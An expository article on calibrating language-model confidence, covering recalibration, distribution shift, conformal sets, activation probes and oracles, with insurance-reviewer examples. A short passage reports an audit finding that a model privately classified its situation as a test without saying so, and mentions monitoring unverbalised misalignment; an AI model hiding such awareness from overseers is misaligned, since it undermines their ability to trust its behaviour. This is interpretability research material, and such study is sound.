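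Isotonic regression, the pooling procedure behind the CORP diagrams, is more flexible and can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits more easily. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Platt scaling reduced a medical probe's average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234.

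No remapping can separate answers that have the same score. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the expected squared error of a remapped score $\tau(s)$ into three parts:

$$\text{outcome noise} + \text{information hidden by the score} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tau(s) - P(\text{right} \mid s))^2\big].$$

The remapping affects only the last part. In their example, every answer has a confidence of 0.9, 80% of the answers are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and the ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 is all hidden information, because someone who could recognise the time-conversion questions would know exactly which answers were wrong.

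### What unlabelled answers can't reveal

Finding the −1.35 required comparing answers with the new policy terms. Half of the scores are 0.9 and half are 0.3, as in December, so every statistic computed from the scores alone is unchanged. In this case the questions and activations haven't changed either, so more elaborate monitoring of the model wouldn't have helped.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and outcomes, and of the new distribution of inputs, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new distribution. That also requires an assumption about the shift that leaves only one possible $P(y \mid x)$. So no single method can work for every kind of shift.

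In the insurance example, suppose 200 new answers arrive without labels, 75 scored at 0.9 and 125 at 0.3. If this is an input shift that doesn't change the share of right answers at each score, then 90% of the first group and 30% of the second are right, or 105 answers in all. If it is a base-rate shift, the shares are 80% and 16%, or 80 answers in all. Both explanations fit the unlabelled scores equally well, so a method that is correct under one is wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves.

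Dey and colleagues quantify the error this ambiguity causes. If the true share at some score could be either 0.7 or 0.9, and unlabelled data fit both equally well, the safest single estimate is 0.8. Its squared error is 0.01 in either case, and any other estimate has a larger error in one of them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a related result for probes on updated models, which is that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every possible update.

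Even a drastic change in the inputs can leave the distribution of scores unchanged. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Szabadváry, 2026) replaced images of handwritten digits with images of letters, selected so that their scores had the same distribution as the digits' scores. A statistical test that monitored the scores for change could not detect the switch. A test on the images themselves could have detected it, which is a reason to monitor more than the final score.

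Label-free estimates can still be useful. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that estimates accuracy as the share of new answers above a confidence threshold chosen on old data. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as precise as those of earlier methods. But it would give the same estimate for January as for December.

### Importance weighting and prior correction

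If the change is known to be an input shift, old labels can still be useful. Importance weighting gives each old answer the weight $P_{\text{new}}(x)/P_{\text{old}}(x)$, so that the old sample resembles the new inputs. Suppose the company has 200 labelled answers at 0.9 from before the flood: 100 premium look-ups, of which 98 are right, and 100 exclusions, of which 82 are right. Exclusions have gone from 50% to 90% of such answers, so each gets a weight of 1.8, and each look-up gets 0.2. The weighted share of right answers is

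$$\frac{0.2 \times 98 + 1.8 \times 82}{0.2 \times 100 + 1.8 \times 100} = 0.836,$$

which is the correct new figure. The uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so these 200 labels are worth about as much as 122 equally weighted ones.

This works because there are two topics and someone can count the questions on each. With several thousand activation values, estimating the ratio is much harder. The method also can't handle a kind of question that never appeared in the old data, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

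For a base-rate shift, the correction follows from Bayes' rule. With $\pi$ for the old share of right answers and $\pi'$ for the new one,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

When the share falls from 60% to 40%, the last factor is 4/9. Multiplying the odds by 4/9 turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.80 and 0.16. This is the same as adding −0.81 to the log-odds, which amounts to Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept that comes from theory.

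When the new base rate is unknown, it can be estimated from unlabelled data, as Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker show in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their procedure corrects each probability for the current guess of the base rate, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats. With 75 answers at 0.9 and 125 at 0.3, the guess goes from 0.60 to 0.525 to 0.476 and settles at 0.40. They tested the procedure on artificial data, with a classifier trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting for the true base rate would have given 94.0%.

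The procedure leaves the January scores unchanged, because their average is still (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and the first guess therefore never moves. If someone checks a random sample and learns that the true share of right answers is now 40%, prior correction gives 0.80 and 0.16. These are improvements, but they are still above the true shares of 0.70 and 0.10. The formula assumes that right answers score 0.9 as often as before, but 35 of the 40 right answers (87.5%) now do, compared with 75% in December.

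The procedure also depends on good calibration before the shift, or on a correction for poor calibration. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) varied the base rate artificially and found that most systems had the lowest calibration error when such a correction came first. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a case where label-free repair could not work. A probe's expected calibration error reached 0.81 on an outside benchmark, and the base-rate estimate relied on the same threshold that had stopped working.

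Other methods replace the missing labels with a second source of information. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a reference model that must already be roughly calibrated. Dey and colleagues use a probe's predictions on new questions to recalibrate a different confidence score. They prove that the probe's errors are harmless if they cancel out among answers with the same score, but a constant bias carries over into the result. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between two answers to the same question. Their guarantee covers the chance that the model will repeat its answer, but doesn't limit how far that chance can be from the chance that the answer is right. Even so, their method substantially improved calibration to correctness across 36 combinations of models and data sets. All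 three methods could fail together in January if the reference model also learned last year's terms.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however good or bad the model is. Suppose every question has a fixed list of possible answers, and the model gives each answer a score for how badly it fits. The method collects the scores of the right answers to 99 questions whose answers are known, and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For a new question, the set contains every candidate that scores at or below the cut-off.

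The proof uses only ranks. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely, the new question's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, assuming no ties. With $n$ labelled questions and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, the same method gives coverage between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

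All three kinds of shift can break exchangeability, and so can a change in the computing setup. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained models fixed and changed only the numerical precision and temperature. On a multiple-choice exam, eight small models had an average coverage of 0.902 when the calibration settings matched those in use, and 0.639 when they differed. Importance weighting can restore the guarantee after an input shift, but Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that the weights must be known or very accurately estimated.

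The conformal guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so it doesn't hold separately for questions whose conformal set contains only one answer. Suppose the guarantee is 90% coverage. Half of the questions get large sets that always include the right answer, and the other half get a single answer that is right 80% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but if a reviewer passes every answer that is alone in its set, one in five of those answers is wrong.

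### Corrections that use outcomes as they arrive

Much stronger guarantees are possible if someone reveals the outcome after each forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. The opponent can keep any fixed rule from being calibrated by making the answer wrong whenever the rule gives 0.5 or more and right whenever it gives less. A forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, because the opponent has to fix each outcome before knowing which number the forecaster will draw.

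Calibration error can take a very large number of answers to become small. Foster and Vohra's bound on the total calibration error after $T$ forecasts grows like $T^{2/3}$, so the average error, which is the ECE without bins, shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 after 1,000 answers and 0.01 after a million. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, lowered the exponent from 0.6667 to 0.6629, which barely changes those figures. The best known lower bound, according to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026), is $T^{0.54389}$, so no method can guarantee an average error below roughly 0.002 after a million answers, again ignoring constants. These are worst-case results, and ordinary customers aren't trying to defeat the forecaster.

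Gibbs and Candès adapt conformal sets in a similar spirit. Their method adjusts the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to choose the cut-off after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ can never drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up all the steps then shows that the average miss rate after $T$ outcomes is within about $181/T$ of the target, whatever the data. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and less than 2 after 10,000.

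The adaptive method was tested on stock market volatility, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A fixed conformal method's coverage strayed far from its 90% target for long periods, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to the target when averaged over windows of 500 trading days.

All of this assumes that outcomes arrive, including outcomes for the high-scoring answers that the insurance reviewer never opens.

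### A single week or group

Foster and Vohra's theorem and Gibbs and Candès's bound both concern averages over a long period. Suppose answers given 0.9 confidence are right 95% of the time in nine weeks out of ten, and 45% of the time in the tenth. Over the year, 90% are right, which is perfect calibration, but in every tenth week 55% of the answers that the reviewer passes at 0.9 are wrong.

If someone checks 50 random answers a day, the adaptive conformal method receives 250 outcomes in a working week. For a week in the middle of the record, the argument behind the $181/T$ bound limits the deviation to about 81 percentage points, so nine in ten sets could miss that week without exceeding the limit. The method can also reach its average by producing sets too broad to be useful. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.1$, 23 misses in a row push $\alpha_t$ below zero, and the next set contains every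 possible answer. In their follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès obtain bounds for shorter periods, but they assume that coverage varies smoothly with $\alpha_t$ to turn these into statements about coverage. No method can respond to outcomes it doesn't have yet. If customers dispute wrong answers a month later, the old correction stays in place for the whole first month after a policy change.

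Averages over groups can mislead in the same way, and the direct remedy is to correct each group separately. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out how many labels this takes for conformal sets when examples are grouped by their correct answer and nothing can be assumed about the shift. Halving the error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels. With ten groups, 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence overall, their procedure requires at least 57 labelled examples per group to set any useful cut-off. A company that checks 50 random answers a day would need about 114 working days to collect that many from a group that makes up 1% of the answers.

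## Experiments on familiar data: building confidence from activations

Researchers build an internal-state calibrator using ordinary statistics and, usually, a few thousand answers with known outcomes. They then test it on new questions, mostly of the same kind as the ones they built it with. Testing on the same kind of question is the easiest test for a calibrator.

### How to build the calibrator

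Building a calibrator starts with collecting questions like those it will be used on, along with the language model's answers. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, build probes for models that forecast news events. For two of those models, they train on 3,945 questions with three sampled answers each. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, train on 1,500 tool calls, which are the commands an agent sends to other software. Three answers to one question provide less information than answers to three different questions, because they share whatever makes the question easy or hard. They must also all be in the training data or all in the test data. Otherwise a probe can do well on the test by recognising a question from training.

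Next, someone has to mark each answer right or wrong. Subramani and colleagues count a tool call as right only if it exactly matches a reference call. Sarfati and colleagues use a second language model as a judge, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The probe learns to predict these labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. In a group where 80% of the answers are right, the judge accepts 82%, so a probe perfectly calibrated to the judge gives a confidence of 0.82 rather than 0.80.

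Then come the activations. A model with 36 layers that processes a 500-token text computes 18,000 lists of them, and the basic recipe keeps one list, from one layer at one token. With these lists as inputs, the researcher fits a linear model by choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2,$$

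where $p_i$ is the logistic function of the raw score. The first part is the log loss. The second is a penalty on large weights, which is necessary because activations have so many values. With 4,096 values per answer and only 2,000 answers, some set of weights will almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the fit would then push every training probability towards 0 or 1. A very large penalty does the opposite, and pulls every probability towards the base rate. So the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, affects calibration as well as ranking.

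Nobody knows in advance which layer, token and penalty will work best. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, choose all three by five-fold cross-validation, which means fitting on four fifths of the training data, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating. Sarfati and colleagues try three kinds of probe on all 36 layers of one model, a total of 108 combinations, at several positions in the text. When that many combinations are compared, the best one scores well partly by luck, so its validation result overstates how good it is. The measure used to choose it matters too, because AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

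Recalibration, for example with Platt scaling, should use answers the probe wasn't trained on, since a probe looks more accurate on its training data than it will on new data. Some researchers skip recalibration and report the raw probabilities. The last step is to score the finished calibrator on questions that weren't used in any earlier step.

A good score on that final set shows that the activations contain information associated with right and wrong answers, and that the probabilities are accurate for this mix of questions. It doesn't show what that information is. An insurance probe might do well only because it detects that a question concerns exclusions, which works until the mix of questions changes. Testing whether the model's ordinary output contains the same information about right and wrong answers requires a separate comparison.

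### Before or after the answer

The two best-known early probes used activations from different points. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", which uses the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, which uses the last token of a finished statement or answer. Kadavath et al. also proposed P(True), which needs no probe. The model is asked whether its own answer is true, and the confidence is the probability of the token "True".

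Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compare ten confidence methods on eleven language models. Besides the usual measures, they test whether a confidence score changes when the answer does. They sample ten answers to each question and group them by meaning. Sensitivity is the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, compared with the average difference within the largest group. Each cell in the table gives the average over the models, first for SciQ (science questions) and then for PopQA (questions about often obscure facts).

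| Method | ECE | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK), before the answer | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SAPLMA, after the answer | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| P(True) | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

P(IK) has the best average rank of the ten methods across all the measures, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how this is possible. Each simulated question has its own chance $q$ of a right answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the estimator gives every answer a score of $q$, regardless of whether it is right. Just by separating easy questions from hard ones, this estimator achieves perfect calibration, a Brier score of 1/6 (the average of $q(1-q)$), and an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83.

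P(IK) does not change with the answer given, and how much this matters depends on the job. The insurance reviewer mostly sees one answer per question, and knowing which questions are hard helps the reviewer decide what to check. But P(IK) is useless for picking the best of several answers or for spotting a rare mistake on an easy question. SAPLMA can in principle do both. Its higher ECE is also easier to fix, because recalibration can shift SAPLMA's scores but can't make P(IK) depend on the answer.

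Even so, SAPLMA's sensitivity is low. At 0.21, it is barely above the 0.18 that purely random scores got in the simulation, although random scores also vary between answers that mean the same thing, and SAPLMA's mostly don't. When two answers differ and both are wrong, an ideal method gives both the same low score, so the best possible sensitivity on real questions is below 1. Sensitivity also ignores whether a score rises or falls, so a method that scores the wrong answer higher still counts as sensitive. The low values for the other methods are therefore harder to interpret than the zeros for P(IK), which are beyond dispute.

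One clear advantage of taking activations before the answer is that the estimate is available before anyone pays for the answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues use it to send each question to the cheapest model likely to solve it. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of their best single model at up to 70% lower cost. They measure how well their probes rank questions, using AUROC. For a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a model that used only the words of the question and 0.61 for the question's length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. These AUROC figures are averages over three sets of problems, and one set, AIME-2025, has only 30 problems, so small differences between the figures mean little.

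Their probes also got worse as the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it writes before answering. From the lowest to the highest, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 and then 0.64. A plausible reason is that with longer reasoning, more of what decides the outcome happens after the probe's activations are taken. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network recovered much of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the highest setting. But the same kind of network did far worse than the linear probe at predicting the success rate rather than a single verdict, so it isn't a dependable fix.

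In forecasting models, by contrast, Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, and that later probes did no better. In a separate experiment, they made a larger forecasting model answer with its reasoning left empty. It gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, and its stated confidence correlated closely with its confidence after reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). An early probe loses little when the answer is largely settled before the reasoning starts.

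Lugoloobi and colleagues also asked what kind of difficulty the activations represent. They used 4,000 competition problems with records of student performance. Probes predicted how hard the problems were for students much better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the former and 0.40 to 0.64 for the latter. The probes trained on the model's own results were still better than the student ratings at predicting where GPT-OSS-20B would fail. But a good part of what such a probe detects may be general difficulty, which is useful only to the extent that the model fails on the same problems as people.

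### One answer or the success rate

A probe's training label can be the verdict on one answer or the model's success rate over many. Yang and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two targets, which follows from the same algebra as the proof that the Brier score is proper. If $q$ is the model's success rate on a question and $s$ is the confidence, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big]}_{\text{error on one answer}}=\underbrace{(s-q)^2}_{\text{error on the success rate}}+\;q(1-q).$$

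Suppose a model answers a question correctly seven times in ten. A probe that always gives 0.7 matches the success rate exactly, but its expected Brier score on a single answer is 0.21. A second probe, which sees the finished answer and gives 0.9 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, lowers that score to 0.034. But the second probe is worse at estimating the success rate, with an average squared error of 0.076 instead of 0. Success rates are therefore the better label for deciding which questions to send to the model, while the correctness of each individual answer is the better label for deciding which answers to check.

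Yang and colleagues show that the result of a single attempt can be a poor guide to whether a model will solve a problem over many attempts. For each of a set of mathematics problems, they predicted the chance that at least one of 64 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B would succeed. Predictions based on knowing for certain whether one attempt was right had a mean squared error of 0.044. A probe trained on success rates, which was given no attempts as input, had an error of 0.003.

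Measuring a model's success rate precisely takes many attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, the share observed in five attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which falls to 7 points with 50 attempts and 5 with 100. Lugoloobi and colleagues were limited to five attempts per problem for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50 for the smaller models, which may be part of the reason its success rate looked hard to predict. Yang and colleagues use 100 attempts per question for evaluation.

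Their probe, which averages the activations over all layers at the question's last token, had the lowest Brier score in 12 of the 21 combinations of three models and seven data sets. The other methods were the model's stated confidence and a version of P(True) that asks about the question alone, each with and without isotonic regression. The probe came first on all seven data sets for Olmo-3-7B and on five for Qwen3-8B. It came first on none for GPT-OSS-20B, whose stated confidence did better on all seven, though on two only after isotonic regression. A probe's value evidently depends on how well the model already states its confidence.

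### Using more than one layer

MICE, the method of Subramani and colleagues, judges tool calls by how they develop across layers, which a probe on one layer ignores. It applies the model's final output step to the activations of every earlier layer, which gives a rough version of the tool call the model would have produced if it had stopped there. A small classifier then computes a confidence from how similar each rough version is to the final call and from the probability the model gave that call. The idea is that a call that forms gradually over many layers deserves more trust than one that changes completely in the last few.

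The test of MICE used three small Llama models and 750 tool calls to 50 different programs. The models' own probabilities had calibration errors between 0.18 and 0.31, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE. The two versions of MICE reduced this to between 0.025 and 0.050. But recalibrating the models' own probabilities, without any internal information, reduced it just as well, to between 0.027 and 0.050, so calibration alone would be no reason to prefer MICE.

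The case for MICE rests on how well agents perform when they act on its confidence estimates. Subramani and colleagues give an agent one point for making a right tool call, nothing for holding back, and a loss for making a wrong call. If the loss is nine points, a call with probability $p$ of being right is worth making when $p-9(1-p)>0$, or $p>0.9$. When the penalty for mistakes was small, all the methods scored nearly the same, because almost every call was worth making. When the penalty was large, agents that used MICE scored higher than those that used recalibrated output probabilities. Two sources with equal calibration error can therefore differ in their value for decisions because they differ in resolution, as Murphy's decomposition would lead one to expect.

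Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, combine layers without training a probe. Their method, EAGLE, prompts the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 9 and takes the activations at the point where the rating would appear. It converts the activations of the last several layers into scores for the ten digits, averages these scores over the layers, and turns them into probabilities. The confidence is the expected rating. If 9 has a probability of 0.5, 7 has 0.3 and 2 has 0.2, the model's written reply would be 9, but the expected rating is 7.0 out of 9, or 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

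With Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions, EAGLE had an ECE of 0.017, and the best of four other methods had 0.155. On a broad set of exam questions, EAGLE's ECE was only 0.004, but its AUROC was 0.55. Giving every answer the base rate as its confidence would do about as well on both measures. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, a score computed from patterns in the model's attention (the part of each layer that moves information between tokens) had the lowest ECE of all ten methods on SciQ, but its AUROC was also 0.55. EAGLE was more informative elsewhere, with AUROCs of up to 0.74, but a reviewer who chose it for its ECE on the exam questions would get scores that hardly help in deciding which answers to check.

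*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) uses the layers in more detail. It describes the path of the activations through the layers with eleven geometric quantities, such as how far a layer's contribution reverses the earlier ones, and gives these to a linear probe that uses only a few of them. When the system could decline to answer doubtful questions, selecting questions to decline based on the probe worked better than using the model's highest output probability, especially where that probability was most badly calibrated. Because each input has a geometric meaning, the probe's weights also indicate in which layers errors develop, and they are easier to interpret than the weights of an ordinary probe on thousands of activation values.

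### Probes on a forecasting model

Forecasting is a good test of confidence numbers because the outcomes are real and the right probability is seldom close to 0 or 1. Sarfati and colleagues work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, and Eternis, which developed the model they examine most closely, Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The model receives a question and retrieved news articles, reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability. Its answers are right about 37% of the time, but the probabilities it states average about 50%.

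The experiments compared several ways to summarise the activations of all the tokens in the text. A plain average weights every token equally, while an attention probe learns which tokens to weight more. A covariance probe records which activation values tend to rise and fall together over the text. Attention and covariance probes ranked answers about equally well, but of the two, only the attention probes were persistently overconfident. The choice of probe therefore determined whether the raw output could be used as a probability.

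On 3,020 forecasts (about ten for each of 302 questions), the covariance probe was no better than the model's stated probability at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The stated probabilities were too high. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated about 0.75. A correction fitted to the stated probabilities might provide much of the probe's improvement in calibration without any access to activations.

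The results for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are more favourable to probes. The models' stated probabilities had ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255, against 0.054 and 0.102 for the probes, and the probes also ranked answers better. However, a model often mentions its answer or a probability while it reasons, so a probe could pick up what anyone can read in the text. Sarfati and colleagues therefore removed the forecasts where this happened. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC advantage persisted, at 0.110. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it shrank from 0.099 to 0.055, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. Only 423 of GLM-4.7-Flash's 2,960 test forecasts were usable for this check, so the result is more inconclusive than negative.

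They also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five points, and in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. This shows that the probe responds to evidence that the written reasoning does not reflect, which is useful when there is no second forecast to compare. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector for this reason, but that overstates the result, because the stated probability moved too and anyone who compared the two forecasts would have noticed.

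### Putting activations into words

A probe can only detect what its labels define. Other tools translate activations into text, so an overseer can ask about anything. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to take activations from another model, the target, along with a question, and answer in ordinary language. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studies a version whose prompt contains ten placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software rescales a vector of the target's activations to the same length as the oracle's own activation vector, then adds it to that vector.

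An oracle's answer may also be wrong, so it needs a confidence number as much as the original answer did. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways to get this number in a guessing game. The target model has learned a secret word and gives hints about it without ever writing it. The oracle has to name the word from the target's activations alone. Each of four oracles played 6,000 rounds, one for each combination of 20 words, 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four oracles.

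| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Output probability of the answer | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| A number the oracle writes | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

Scoring the candidates had the best AUROC on every oracle, and the written number had the worst. Agreement and output probability took second and third place in varying order, and the label always came fourth. Scoring the candidates also raised the share of correct answers from 22–43% to 53–65%. When the oracle writes freely, words such as "secret" and "password" take up probability that would otherwise go to the right word, and a fixed list of candidates prevents this. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden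 objective has no such list, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement among samples for that case. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune how varied the samples should be.

The written number failed because it was almost always high. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one example, an oracle gave 100% to both the right word, "blue", and a wrong one, while agreement among samples gave 75% and 10%. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to instruction training, which pushes chat models towards high stated confidence whatever the evidence. The comparison with the label method supports their explanation, because that method asks the oracle the same question. The oracle must choose among five labels from "very low" to "very high", and the software uses the probability of each label instead of the oracle's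 choice. The most likely label was nearly always "very high", but its exact probability did separate right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the oracle's output probabilities contained information that was lost when it wrote a single number.

All four oracles share a training recipe, and a secret word is much simpler to recover than a reason or an intention. The game also tests whether the oracle describes the target correctly, but the insurance reviewer needs to know whether the target's answer is correct. An oracle could perfectly describe how a model arrived at a false belief about a policy.

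Natural language autoencoders, the translation method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, don't need questions with known answers. One model turns activations into a description, with no probability attached, and a second turns the description back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. It does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model had classified its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

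In December 2026 Lindsey described how Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, now puts more of its effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One goal is to monitor misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and Lindsey lists improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect activations. Even a perfect monitor for misalignment could miss an honest mistake about an exclusion.

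## Control experiments: does internal access add anything?

Activations contain no information about an answer that isn't already in the text the model processed and in the model's weights. The model computes every activation from these two things, so anyone who has both can recompute the activations exactly. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the consequence as a proposition. Write $O$ for everything an observer can see up to the moment when a probe takes its input, and $A = f(O)$ for the activations. Any rule $h$ that works from the activations can be rewritten as $h(f(O))$, which works from the text. The best possible predictor from the text is therefore at least as good as the best possible predictor from the activations. In the notation of information theory,

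$$I(y; A \mid O) = 0,$$

where the left side is the information that the activations add about the outcome $y$ for someone who already has $O$. The random choice of tokens is no exception, because the chosen tokens become part of the text. But $O$ has to include everything the model processed. If the developer hides the model's written reasoning, the activations may well contain something the observer lacks.

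The proposition concerns the best possible predictor, which nobody has. A number's prime factors contain no information that the number itself doesn't, but anyone who needs them would rather not have to work them out. In the same way, a model has already done a great deal of computation on a question, and a probe can use the results for almost nothing. Gao therefore separates several claims. Good results on new questions show only that the information is accessible. To show that a probe adds something, it has to beat a competent rival that sees the same text at the same point. To show that it saves data or computing, someone has to compare it with the rival on equal resources. (A useful alarm needs more again, and in Gao's experiments some probes that ranked well failed at a fixed false-alarm rate.)

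So the answer to whether internal access adds anything depends on the rival. The cheapest serious one is the model's own output.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models a task with one-word answers, so that the style of an answer couldn't reveal whether it was right. They started from 600 logical arguments, with 30 structures in 20 subject areas. For each argument, they asked the models whether the true conclusion follows from the premises, then asked the same about a false conclusion that differed by a single edit, such as an added "not".

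Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right only when the conclusion was valid, which was exactly half the time. A linear probe on the activations of layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

The probe's success suggests that the model computed whether each conclusion was valid, but its answers did not reflect the result. Most of this information was also available from the model's output margin, which is the last layer's score for YES minus its score for NO. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the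 model answered YES every time. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to about 2.93, a value they fitted on other structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

Because half of the conclusions were valid, the threshold could be set at the median margin without any fitting, and this also gave 81% accuracy. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while the order of the margins stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.79).

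The margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, with weights fixed by the model's training. A probe can use other weights and other layers, so it could outperform the margin, but there was little room for improvement in larger models.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
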